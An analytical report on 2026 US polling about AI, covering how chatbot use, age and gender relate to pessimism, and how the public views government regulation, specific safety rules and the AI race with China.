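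National trends are a weak test of whether using chatbots reassures people. According to Gottfried and colleagues, the share of adults who use chatbots rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though Pew changed the wording slightly. Concern about AI did not fall, which seems to be evidence against such an effect. But suppose each new user became 25 points less likely to be pessimistic, which is the whole summer gap between non-users and heavy users. With 16% of adults taking up chatbots, pessimism would fall by just 4 points nationally, and a few bad news stories could cancel that out.

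Experiments are better at separating cause from effect, because the researcher decides who gets the experience. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes one in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv randomly assigned more than 1,500 workers to do tasks for either a human manager or an algorithmic "AI boss". Weeks later, the experience had made little difference to their views on using AI in government decisions. Factual information about the technology had a much larger effect. This is only indirect evidence about the APPC's heavy users, because working for an algorithm is not much like asking a chatbot to fix a spreadsheet.

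Other researchers have followed people as they used AI. In *Tailored to you*, participants rated their chatbot as more competent and more useful as the sessions went on. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (2026), people who developed scientific ideas with AI saw more practical use in it afterwards, but expected less of its efficiency and of their own ability to fit it into their research. People in both studies came to think the tool was more useful, which doesn't mean they thought it would be good for the country, but the results fit the pattern in the APPC's data. If people mainly learn from experience that AI is useful, they could become more hopeful about its effect on education without changing their minds about privacy.

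### A puzzling fall in use

Reported AI use fell between the two waves, even though almost all the respondents were the same people. The share who had not used AI in the past month rose from 16% to 21%, and the share who used it almost every day fell from 22% to 16%. Both changes are probably too large to be explained by sampling error.

Some people may really have stopped using AI, but there is no sign that students on summer vacation caused the fall in use. The share of people who said they never use AI rose by nine points among those aged 65 and over and by only three among those under 30, though with groups this small, the difference between the two changes could be chance.

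The wording of the question is a more likely explanation. Respondents were asked how often they "use or interact with" AI, and they may not know what counts. In Pew's February survey, 60% said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10% weren't sure. Someone could reasonably count those summaries in March, forget about them in July, and appear to have stopped using AI.

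If people who dislike AI became less willing to count reading a search summary as "using" it, some pessimists would have moved into the non-user group without changing their habits or opinions. Pessimism would then have risen among non-users and fallen among users, which is what happened between the waves. Sampling error could also explain those changes, since the margin for the change among non-users is about ±12 points. Either way, the 25-point gap between users and non-users in the summer probably overstates how much difference regular use makes.

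### Young adults use AI more and expect worse

Adults under 30 are among the most pessimistic about AI's effects, even though they are among its most frequent users.

| | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPC, spring: negative effect on the US | 53% | 47% | 36% | 32% |
| APPC, summer: negative effect on the US | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |
| Pew, February: negative effect on society | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
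| Pew, February: negative effect on you | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| Pew, June: more concerned than excited | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| APPC, summer: heavy users | 37% | 46% | 29% | 21% |
| Pew, February: use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |

The February figures come from *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). Young people can be more pessimistic than older people even if, among people of the same age, AI users are less pessimistic than non-users. The APPC's finding that the gap between users and non-users remains after controlling for age suggests that both patterns hold. If anything, comparing people of the same age should make that gap larger, because heavy use is more common in the more pessimistic age groups.

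Older adults were the most likely to be more concerned than excited about AI. In Pew's February survey, 21% of those 65 and over were unsure about its effect on society, compared with 8% of those under 30. This uncertainty doesn't fully explain why younger adults were more likely to expect a negative effect. Leaving out people who were unsure, 52% of the youngest group and 44% of the oldest expected one.

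Young adults' pessimism about AI is fairly new. In 2021, 25% of adults under 30 told Pew they were more excited than concerned about AI, and 31% were more concerned. By June 2026, those figures were 11% and 55%. In Gallup's polling, the share of adults under 30 who said AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The share who said they had no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% in 2025 to 41% in 2026.

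Young people don't stand out in expecting AI to reduce jobs, although jobs are the usual explanation for their pessimism. In Pew's surveys, the share of under-30s who expected fewer jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, but this only brought them level with people aged 30 to 64. In Gallup's survey, people aged 45 to 59 were more likely to expect job losses (84%) than those under 30 (75%). CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May, younger people were somewhat less likely than older people to expect AI to reduce jobs, and suggests that familiarity with AI may be the reason.

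Among the APPC's thirteen areas, the youngest and oldest adults differed most on the environment and utility costs. 67% of those under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 and over. For utility costs, the figures were 53% and 25%. Both areas relate to AI's use of electricity and water, and young adults were also the most opposed to new data centers nearby. The smallest difference was over privacy, which most people of every age expected AI to harm.

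Gottfried and colleagues found that 20% of adults under 30 thought chatbots hurt their creativity, while 25% thought chatbots helped it. Among people 65 and over, 2% said chatbots hurt their creativity, but few of them used chatbots.

### Women are more negative than men

The APPC's toplines don't break down results by gender, but Pew's February survey does. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026), 43% of women and 36% of men expected AI to have a negative effect on society. The gap was wider for positive expectations, with 22% of men expecting a positive effect, twice the share of women who did. Women were also more likely to think AI was advancing too quickly (68% to 58%).

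Men were almost evenly split on how AI would affect their own lives, with 29% expecting a positive effect and 27% a negative one. Among women, 17% expected a positive effect and 33% a negative one.

Men and women were about equally likely to use chatbots (50% and 47%), though men were more likely to use them every day (27% compared with 20%). That difference is too small to explain the 7-point gap in pessimism. Even if daily users were 25 points less likely to be pessimistic than everyone else, the extra daily users among men would lower men's pessimism by less than 2 points. Men may get more out of chatbots, or think they do. Among men, 35% said chatbots helped their productivity, compared with 25% of women.

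### Experts are more optimistic, depending on the expert

People who work on AI usually expect more good from it than the public does. In 2024 Pew surveys summarized by Stanford HAI, 73% of experts and 23% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on how people do their jobs. For the economy, the figures were 69% and 21%. These results may be out of date, though the public's 21% is close to the 19% in the APPC's spring wave.

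The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a newer comparison, from a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May. The survey asked AI experts, superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting events) and members of the public about AI's impact on the United States over the next twenty years. Among the experts, 57.5% forecast a positive impact, compared with 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public.

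That public figure is more than twice the 16% Pew found when it asked about society over the same period. The answer options may have differed, but the sample is probably a large part of the reason. People willing to regularly answer detailed questions about the future of AI, as the institute's panel does, are unlikely to be typical. The gap of about 15 points that the institute found between experts and the public may therefore be too small.

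The experts also expected AI to be more important than the public did. The institute asked its panel to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the experts' 2026 average was 8.06 and the public's was 7.25, so it is hard to attribute the public's pessimism to an exaggerated idea of what AI will be able to do. On one question, experts were as pessimistic as the public, with 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

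Not every group of specialists is optimistic. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a 2025 survey of 76 AI researchers and industry professionals and 212 members of the public. In it, 51% of the specialists and 77% of the public expected AI's long-term impact on society to be negative. Most respondents were European, and Loakman and Lin recruited them through university email lists, social media and a website where people swap surveys, so the percentages are weak evidence about Americans or about AI specialists in general.

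Experts may also be optimistic for the same reason that heavy users are. People who expect AI to do harm are less likely to make a career of it, and people who work in AI have a financial interest in its success. Experts' greater knowledge of AI may also explain some of their optimism, but comparing them with the public can't show how much.

Experts and the public also differ over remedies for job losses. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found that experts strongly favored targeted help such as retraining, while the public also supported a job guarantee and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

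## What it means to say government has done too little

In both waves, the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked respondents for their overall view of government efforts "to regulate artificial intelligence (AI)". They could answer that "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount". The brackets probably mark the two answers whose order SSRS randomized so that neither gained from coming first.

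| Answer | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Too little | 65% | 68% |
| About the right amount | 26% | 22% |
| Too much | 8% | 8% |
| Not sure | 1% | 1% |

The rise in the share of people who said "too little" could be due to chance. The unrounded increase is 2.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of ±4.7 if the two waves are treated as separate samples. Among people who answered both times, the increase was 3.4 points, with a margin of ±3.7. Opinion may have shifted slightly toward "too little", but in both waves about eight times as many people said "too little" as said "too much".

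### A verdict on the past

In this question, respondents rate what government has already done. The wording doesn't specify which government, so a respondent might be thinking of Congress, the president, a state legislature or all of them together. It also doesn't mention any particular rule.

People can therefore give the same answer for incompatible reasons. A mother who wants chatbots kept away from her children would say "too little". So might the founder of a small AI company who wants Congress to replace the differing state rules with one light national law. The founder thinks Washington has been too slow, but wants less regulation than there is now.

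The headline of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's May press release says Americans "want more regulation", and the text later describes a "demand for regulation", but the survey never asked what people wanted next. The inference is probably right for most of them, because a pollster that did ask got a similar number. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 66% wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less.

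Navigator, a progressive polling project, also found that support for more regulation had risen six points since December 2025. The December survey had a main sample of 1,000 registered voters, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*. If the October sample was about as large, chance alone could produce a change of four or five points, so the rise is probably real but may be small.

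People who want more regulation may not support a particular law. Their support depends on what the law requires and what they would have to give up for it, and the APPC asked about neither.

### Almost nobody was unsure

Only 1% of respondents told the APPC they were not sure whether the government had done enough, which is surprisingly low for a question about its record on a new technology. In the same spring interviews, 9% were unsure how AI would affect the country and 33% were unsure which level of government should lead on regulating it. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 23% and 42% were unsure on those two questions, but only 1% were unsure about the government's record.

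The most likely explanation is that the regulation question didn't explicitly offer "not sure" as an answer, while the other two did. If so, some of the people who said "too little" must have been guessing or expressing a general feeling that nobody is in charge of AI. That feeling is worth knowing about, but it is different from having examined the government's record and judged it inadequate.

The toplines don't include the same question about any other issue, such as drug prices or road safety. If most Americans say the government has done "too little" about almost everything, then 65% is less remarkable than it looks.

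### Pessimists supply about half of the 65%

People who expected AI to harm the country were much more likely to say government has done "too little", according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring topline. But 57% of people who expected equal amounts of good and harm also said so, as did 43% of those who expected a very positive effect.

Each group's contribution to the national figure is its share of the public multiplied by the percentage of its members who said "too little". For example, people who expected a very negative effect were 22% of the public, and 83% of them said "too little", so they contribute 0.22 × 83, or about 18 percentage points.

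| Expected effect on the US | Share of the public | Said "too little" | Points contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 7% | 43% | 3.0 |
| Somewhat positive | 11% | 47% | 5.2 |
| Equally positive and negative | 32% | 57% | 18.2 |
| Somewhat negative | 20% | 79% | 15.8 |
| Very negative | 22% | 83% | 18.3 |
| Not sure | 9% | about 55% | 4.9 |
| **Everyone** | **100%** | **65%** | **65.4** |

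The topline has no row for people who were unsure about AI's effect, so their figures here come from subtracting the other groups from the total. Because the published percentages are rounded, the 55% could be off by 20 points.

The two pessimistic groups account for about 34 of the 65 percentage points. The other 31, nearly half, come from people who did not predict that AI would do more harm than good. If the pessimists had answered like people who expected mixed effects, the national figure would have been about 55% instead of 65%, still a majority.

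People can be optimistic about AI and still want more rules for it, just as most people who like flying also want someone to inspect the planes. Navigator found that 57% of people who said they loved AI wanted more regulation of it, as did 62% of frequent users.

According to the APPC's press release, a majority of the most optimistic group (53%) thought the government had done about the right amount. But that group had only 84 people, which gives a margin of error of about ±14 points, so the survey can't show whether "too little" or "about right" was the more common view among them.

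Surprisingly, the most pessimistic group was also the most likely to say the government had done *too much* (12%, compared with 4% of the most optimistic). The numbers are small, but some of these people may have meant that the government had done too much to promote AI, or they may distrust the government and AI about equally.

The results by age and AI use are further evidence that answering "too little" does not just reflect pessimism about AI. In the summer, non-users were 25 points more likely than heavy users to expect AI to harm the country, but only 8 points more likely to say "too little" (71% versus 63%). People aged 65 and over were the least pessimistic age group in the spring, and the most likely to say "too little" (73%).

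Older people also stood out in a poll of 1,002 registered voters that Fox News (2026) published in May, in which 84% of voters aged 65 and over thought it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, compared with 69% of those under 30 and 77% overall. In the APPC's summer wave, adults under 30 were at least as likely as the oldest group to say "too little" (74% and 70%). Perhaps many young adults think the government has done too little to regulate AI but consider other issues more urgent.

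### What the federal government had done by March 2026

No federal law gave any agency broad power over how companies develop or use AI. Members of Congress had introduced hundreds of bills mentioning AI since 2017, but fewer than 30 had become law by May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Nearly half of those were provisions in spending or defense bills. Others funded research or told federal agencies how to manage their own use of AI. For private companies, the government relied mostly on older laws and voluntary promises.

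Congress had acted on some narrower problems. In 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which targets sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* reports that Congress passed a defense act that December with provisions on AI in the military and intelligence agencies.

The Trump administration had been very active on AI regulation, mainly in reducing or preventing it. In July 2025 it published an AI Action Plan, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces. The plan calls AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy" (AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025)). It credits Trump with rescinding President Biden's main executive order on AI and tells federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder the technology. It also tells them to consider withholding AI-related funds from states whose regulations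 might make the money less effective. But it also supports government testing of AI models and research into how they work.

Congress considered stopping states from regulating AI but decided against it. An early version of the 2025 budget law would have required states to refrain from regulating AI for ten years if they wanted certain federal money for AI infrastructure (IPWatchdog, *Trump AI Plan Would Penalize States with Regulations Deemed Burdensome*, 2025). In the Senate, 99 senators voted against including the provision (Jackson, *Developing or Using Artificial Intelligence?*, 2025). Another attempt failed that autumn (DLA Piper, *New Executive Order aims to preempt state AI regulation*, 2025).

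Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), says that AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and the secretary of commerce 90 days to list state laws the administration considered too onerous. It also said that states with laws on the list should lose some of their federal broadband money.

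An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the order also called for a proposal that Congress could pass. The administration published one on 20 March 2026, the last day of the APPC's spring wave. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks Congress to override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI and to bar states from regulating its development. It opposes creating a new federal body to regulate AI, but asks for some new rules, including age checks on AI services that children are likely to use, and features to reduce the risk of self-harm and sexual exploitation.

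CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the framework is only a list of recommendations to Congress, so none of it was binding. The framework could hardly have affected the spring results, since nearly everyone had already answered when it came out.

### What the states had done

By contrast, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, according to a National Conference of State Legislatures count cited in ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*. By that December, the law firm Orrick was tracking more than 160 state AI laws (*AI Law Center*, 2025).

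Many of these laws are narrow, but several of the larger states had put real obligations on companies:

- California requires developers of generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, to disclose information about their training data. It also passed a law on "companion chatbots", which people use for friendship or emotional support. The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker* describes this as the first comprehensive state law of its kind. It took effect on 1 January 2026.
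- Colorado passed a consumer protection law in 2024 that covers discrimination by AI systems. Trump's December order singles it out for criticism, arguing that it may force AI models to give false answers.
- Texas has a Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, and Illinois amended its Human Rights Act to cover AI. Both changes took effect in January 2026.

In March 2026, a respondent thinking of the federal government could reasonably say that government had done very little to regulate AI, but a Californian thinking of the state legislature would have had a harder time saying so. The APPC's question combines both kinds of answer, and its toplines don't break the results down by state.

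### A busy June

Between the two waves, the federal government became much more involved with frontier models, the most capable AI systems. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that deals mainly with the risk of AI-assisted hacking. It directs officials to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models were powerful enough to need special attention. Developers could then give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

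The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in that section authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new models. Officials had 60 days to design it, and that deadline fell after the summer wave ended.

Two weeks later the administration acted far more forcefully, imposing export controls on two models from the AI company Anthropic after a report that someone had found a way around the safeguards on one of them (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Anthropic could not selectively block foreign users, so it withdrew both models worldwide. The government lifted the controls fully on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to limit a new family of models to customers it had vetted, and OpenAI complied.

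Congress was still mostly drafting AI legislation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page proposal that would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits twice a year. Companies that broke the rules could face fines of up to $1 million a day. The proposal would also suspend state laws on the development of AI models for three years, including frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

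The House Science Committee approved ten AI bills in the same month, but some were very modest. One that passed 29–0 would produce voluntary guidelines to help federal agencies prepare their data for training AI. A House bill introduced on 23 July, four days after the survey's summer wave ended, would require transparency and audits and let the Commerce Department suspend models in an emergency (Whitford, 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*).

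States also used laws that aren't specific to AI. In June, Florida sued OpenAI under the state's consumer protection law, accusing the company of presenting ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to harmful content. A respondent who counted only new AI laws as regulation would miss lawsuits like this.

The share saying "too little" stayed level or rose slightly despite the government's measures in June, which should have lowered it if people were judging by how much the government did. Many respondents probably never heard about the export controls, which lasted about two weeks. The June measures also had little to do with privacy, children's safety or jobs, the three areas where the APPC's respondents expected AI to do the most damage.

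Others may have followed the news and concluded that the government was improvising. Trahan complained that officials were deciding "company by company" who could have the newest models, with "No law. No process. No oversight." Someone who agreed could think the government had interfered drastically with one company and still done too little to regulate AI.

### Little confidence that the government would do it well

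In Pew's February survey, Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of adults had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, up from 62% in 2024.

About two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little, and about two-thirds doubted that it could do the job well. If both surveys accurately describe the same public, at least 32% of Americans held both views, because the two shares (65% and 67%) add up to 132%. The true overlap is probably a good deal larger.

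The two views are consistent, because past inaction is a good reason for low confidence. A tenant whose landlord has ignored a leaking roof for a year will say the landlord has done too little, and will also have little confidence that the landlord would fix it properly. People may also doubt current officials more than the government as an institution, and the partisan pattern in Pew's results suggests that some do.

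Opponents of new AI rules often cite distrust of government, but most of the public doesn't seem to accept that argument, since just 8% told the APPC that the government had done too much. One reason may be that many people don't want to leave AI to companies either. In Pew's survey, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. At least 26% of adults therefore lacked confidence in both the government and the companies.

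Still, low confidence should affect how we read the 65%, because many people who want the government to do more might turn against a specific plan once they learned which agency would run it.

### Who should be in charge

In the spring, the APPC asked whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI. Among respondents, 52% chose the federal government, 15% chose the states, and 33% were not sure. The center did not repeat the question in the summer.

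Among people who chose between the federal government and the states, 78% chose the federal government. But the survey had no option for the two to share the job or for both to stay out of it, so some of the 33% who didn't choose a side may have had a clear opinion. Familiarity with AI also seems to matter, as 57% of heavy users chose the federal government, compared with 38% of non-users.

Support for state regulation is much higher when people don't have to choose between the states and the federal government. Fox News asked voters separately how much responsibility each of several groups should have for regulating AI. 51% said the federal government should have a great deal, 39% said state governments should, and 54% said the tech industry should. The tech industry figure is hard to interpret, because voters could have meant that companies should write their own rules or that they should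 answer for the harm they cause.

That 52% want the federal government to lead is therefore weak evidence of support for the Trump administration's plan to override state laws. Someone can want Congress to set national rules and also want their state to be free to add stricter ones. In March 2026 there was also no broad federal law to replace the state laws, so respondents who chose the federal government were choosing rules that did not yet exist.

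Navigator Research gave people a longer list in October and asked them to pick the three they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Trusted to regulate AI | Share who picked it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and the AI industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, similar to the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organization, such as one run by the United Nations | 21% |
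| None of those listed | 17% |

Because people could pick three options, the 33% for a new agency doesn't mean the other 67% opposed one. Many more still chose independent experts, which makes sense in a country where most people doubt both the government and the companies.

Independent experts have no power to regulate. They can inspect an AI model only if the company allows it or a law requires it, and only a government can pass that law. The draft from Obernolte and Trahan is fairly close to what Navigator's respondents seem to want, because outside auditors would do the inspections and federal regulators would receive reports of serious incidents. The White House's March recommendations are further away, since they reject a new federal regulator and rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards.

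## Which rules people support, and what they would give up for them

When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little to regulate AI, it didn't mention any downside to regulation, so people could answer "too little" without weighing a tradeoff. Other pollsters have asked about particular rules, and some have mentioned a downside, usually slower progress or a Chinese lead in AI.

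### Support for particular rules

In June 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,690 adults about rules for the most powerful AI systems. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 89% supported making companies publish their safety test results, and 89% supported an independent review before a system goes into use. Eighty percent would let the federal government block the release of a system found to pose a risk.

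Several other polls in 2026 asked about similar rules. In September, Quinnipiac University asked about requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards. *Voters Overwhelmingly Support White House Draft Executive Order* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a May poll in which YouGov and the Institute for Family Studies asked 1,000 Americans whether the White House should vet AI systems for safety. ARI's *National Tracking Poll #2605066* (2026) asked 750 Republican voters whether the government should be able to delay a system that national security experts considered a serious cybersecurity or biological threat. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters in June about three kinds of government checks on AI.

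| Rule | Poll | For | Against | Unsure or neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish safety test results | Verasight | 89% | 11% | – |
| Independent review before use | Verasight | 89% | 11% | – |
| Independent safety standards, even if AI slows down | Quinnipiac University | 86% | 9% | 5% |
| White House vetting for safety | Mitchell | 82% | 4% | 14% |
| Power to delay a dangerous system (Republican voters) | ARI | 81% | 8% | 10% |
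| Power to block a risky system | Verasight | 80% | about 20% | – |
| Mandatory safety tests before release | AI Policy Institute | 71% | 13% | 16% |
| Formal review before release | AI Policy Institute | 65% | 19% | 16% |
| Federal national-security testing | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 23% | 18% |

ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation) and the AI Policy Institute both campaign for AI regulation, while Verasight paid for its own poll. The AI Policy Institute's figures are nonetheless the lowest in the table. The answer options explain much of the difference. Verasight's published answers on safety test results add up to 100% with nobody unsure, while about one in six of the institute's respondents took no side. Among those who did, 85% supported mandatory safety tests, close to Verasight's 89%.

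Some of the questions are also hard to say no to. ARI asked about an AI system that experts had already judged dangerous, so respondents did not have to judge the danger themselves. In practice, the company that built the system may well disagree with the experts.

Verasight also asked who should generally have the final say when the government and an AI company disagree over safety. Among respondents, 49% said the government, 16% said the company, and 35% were not sure. Yet 80% of the same respondents had supported giving the government the power to block a risky system. At least 31% therefore supported that power without saying the government should have the final say, even though the government would rarely need to use it unless the company disagreed.

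### The argument about China

The main argument against strict rules is that they would slow American companies and let China take the lead. President Trump made it on 13 September 2026, the day after the heads of several leading AI companies endorsed an industry slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). He accepted that "we can put guardrails" on AI but didn't say which, and he dismissed the warnings as about "things that won't happen".

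David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, defended the same policy that weekend, according to *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026). He had been more specific in June, when he warned on Fox Business that with "an FDA for AI", meaning government approval of new models similar to drug approval, "we could lose this AI race to China" (quoted in *People around the world see a winner on AI*).

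Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, pushed for the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which criticizes the race argument, quotes Cruz's view that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations".

The argument is roughly that safety reviews take time, so a company waiting for approval falls behind one that isn't, and Chinese companies will not wait. On this view, whoever has the best AI will gain economic and military power that others may never match. A strict American rule could therefore leave Americans less safe even if it made each American model safer, because the most powerful models would be Chinese. Trump added that winning would itself help with the technology's risks.

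Each step is open to dispute. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Democrats also want to stay ahead of China but argue that well-designed rules can help innovation. The administration was not united either. About a month before Sacks's warning, a White House economic adviser had said it was considering safety tests similar to drug approval. Opinion polls can show whether Americans still want the rules after hearing that rules might slow AI down or help China, but they can't show who is right.

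### When the price is slower AI

Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report a 2025 survey that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American competitiveness in technology. The survey asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if that meant developing AI more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that meant fewer such rules. Eighty percent chose the rules, 9% chose speed and 11% were unsure.

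This sponsor had no obvious reason to want a result in favor of slower AI, but the wording made the rules option more appealing. "Maintain" suggests that adequate rules already exist, and "as quickly as possible" is an extreme position that someone worried only about red tape might not share. The rules option also included data security, which is popular in its own right.

Quinnipiac's question also included a trade-off, and 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". The poll came out on 30 September 2026, after weeks of alarming news about AI. But Gallup found almost as much support for safety rules in 2025, so the news can't be the main reason.

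Both questions are poor measures of what people would give up for AI rules, because most Americans already think AI is moving too fast. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. These people would welcome slower AI, so accepting it is not a sacrifice for them.

Fox News' *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation* reports a similar result from May, when 80% of voters thought regulation should prioritize protecting the public and 19% thought it should prioritize promoting innovation. That question at least offered innovation, which most people like, as the alternative. But protecting the public also sounds appealing, and a voter might reasonably expect good rules to do both.

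### When the price is losing to China

Falling behind China is harder to accept, because most Americans want their country to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* reports that 72% of the 2,000 people surveyed rated the importance of American leadership at 6 or more out of 10, and 37% gave it a 10.

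Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found that 43% of its 3,488 respondents in June called American leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, for a total of 77%. The 43% seems to conflict with the other two surveys, but all three are consistent if most Americans want the country to lead and many of them don't feel strongly about it.

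In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh American leadership in AI against stricter rules. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead to China. A majority had also preferred stricter rules in a March 2025 survey, even if American companies might become less competitive. Most voters in that earlier survey also supported keeping the lead and slowing China's progress. Swartz's article doesn't give the percentages, so a majority could mean 51% or 80%.

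Politico's poll in May gives numbers, but only for people who voted for Trump in 2024. Among those who did not identify with Trump's MAGA movement, 54% wanted AI to be safe and well regulated even if China developed it faster. MAGA voters split evenly, with 42% choosing safety and 42% choosing to beat China even if that meant fewer safeguards. Because these voters are the most likely to trust Trump on the subject, an even split is weak support for putting the race with China first. Still, the split was much closer than on any question where the only downside of regulation was slower AI.

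*AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) covers a March poll in which more people supported guardrails than thought it important for America to lead China in technology. The poll is weaker evidence than the headline suggests, because comparing support for two separate ideas doesn't show which one people would give up. The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organizations that campaigns for limits on how AI companies use artists' work, sponsored the poll.

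Trump's argument about losing the lead in AI assumes that America has it, so it may also be less persuasive to people who don't think it does. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in AI and 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% were not sure. People who think China is already ahead might see little left to lose, or they might want the United States to move even faster.

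Some people share Trump's worry about China but see it as a reason for an international agreement. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reports that some conservative men feared that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would make China do the same. Most of them supported a binding international agreement. In ARI's poll, 77% of Republican voters supported Trump negotiating the kind of agreement with China that the question described. An agreement would remove the disadvantage of acting alone if China kept to it, but that would be hard to ensure.

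### What people want the government to put first

The AP-NORC Center's September poll also asked how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting American workers, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Most also rated economic growth and limiting environmental harm highly. About half gave technological innovation a high rating, and slightly fewer gave one to competing with China.

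AP-NORC's respondents rated each goal separately and could call all of them extremely important, so they didn't have to choose between goals. Keeping AI under human control is also an easy goal to endorse, because hardly anyone argues against it. But the low ranking of competition with China is informative, because the same people rated every goal on the same scale. The share who rated competition highly was roughly 30 percentage points lower than the share who rated human control highly. AP-NORC's figure of just under half for competition is also close to Pew's 43%, which came from a different panel three months earlier.

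### How the wording changes the answer

People tend to agree with statements that a pollster puts to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias, or acquiescence. Some respondents are being polite, some are in a hurry, and some can think of reasons for the statement more easily than reasons against it. The effect is strongest when people have no firm opinion, which is common on AI policy.

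The AI Policy Institute's survey used three formats, and its results differ in the way agreement bias would predict.

| Format | Example | Range of support for the safety side |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree with a statement | The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 82% to 86% |
| Choose between two approaches | Required or voluntary safety review | 62% to 78% |
| Support or oppose one proposal | Mandatory safety tests before release | 59% to 71% |

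This test doesn't isolate the bias, because the questions also differ in content. An off switch may be more popular than a safety review. To measure the bias, a pollster would give a random half of the sample a statement and the other half its reverse, such as "companies should be free to build AI without an off switch". If 86% agreed with the first version but only 70% disagreed with the second, wording would account for much of the difference.

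Two of the institute's questions are fairly similar. In one, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it. In the other, people chose between mandatory safety standards and a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. The standards were chosen by 66% and the ban by 21%. Smarter-than-human AI may sound further off than the next model, but many people who agreed with the first statement must have rejected a similar policy when offered an alternative.

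When the institute changed the alternative to no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. A campaigner could truthfully report either almost four-to-one support for banning more powerful AI or three-to-one opposition, depending on which question they cited.

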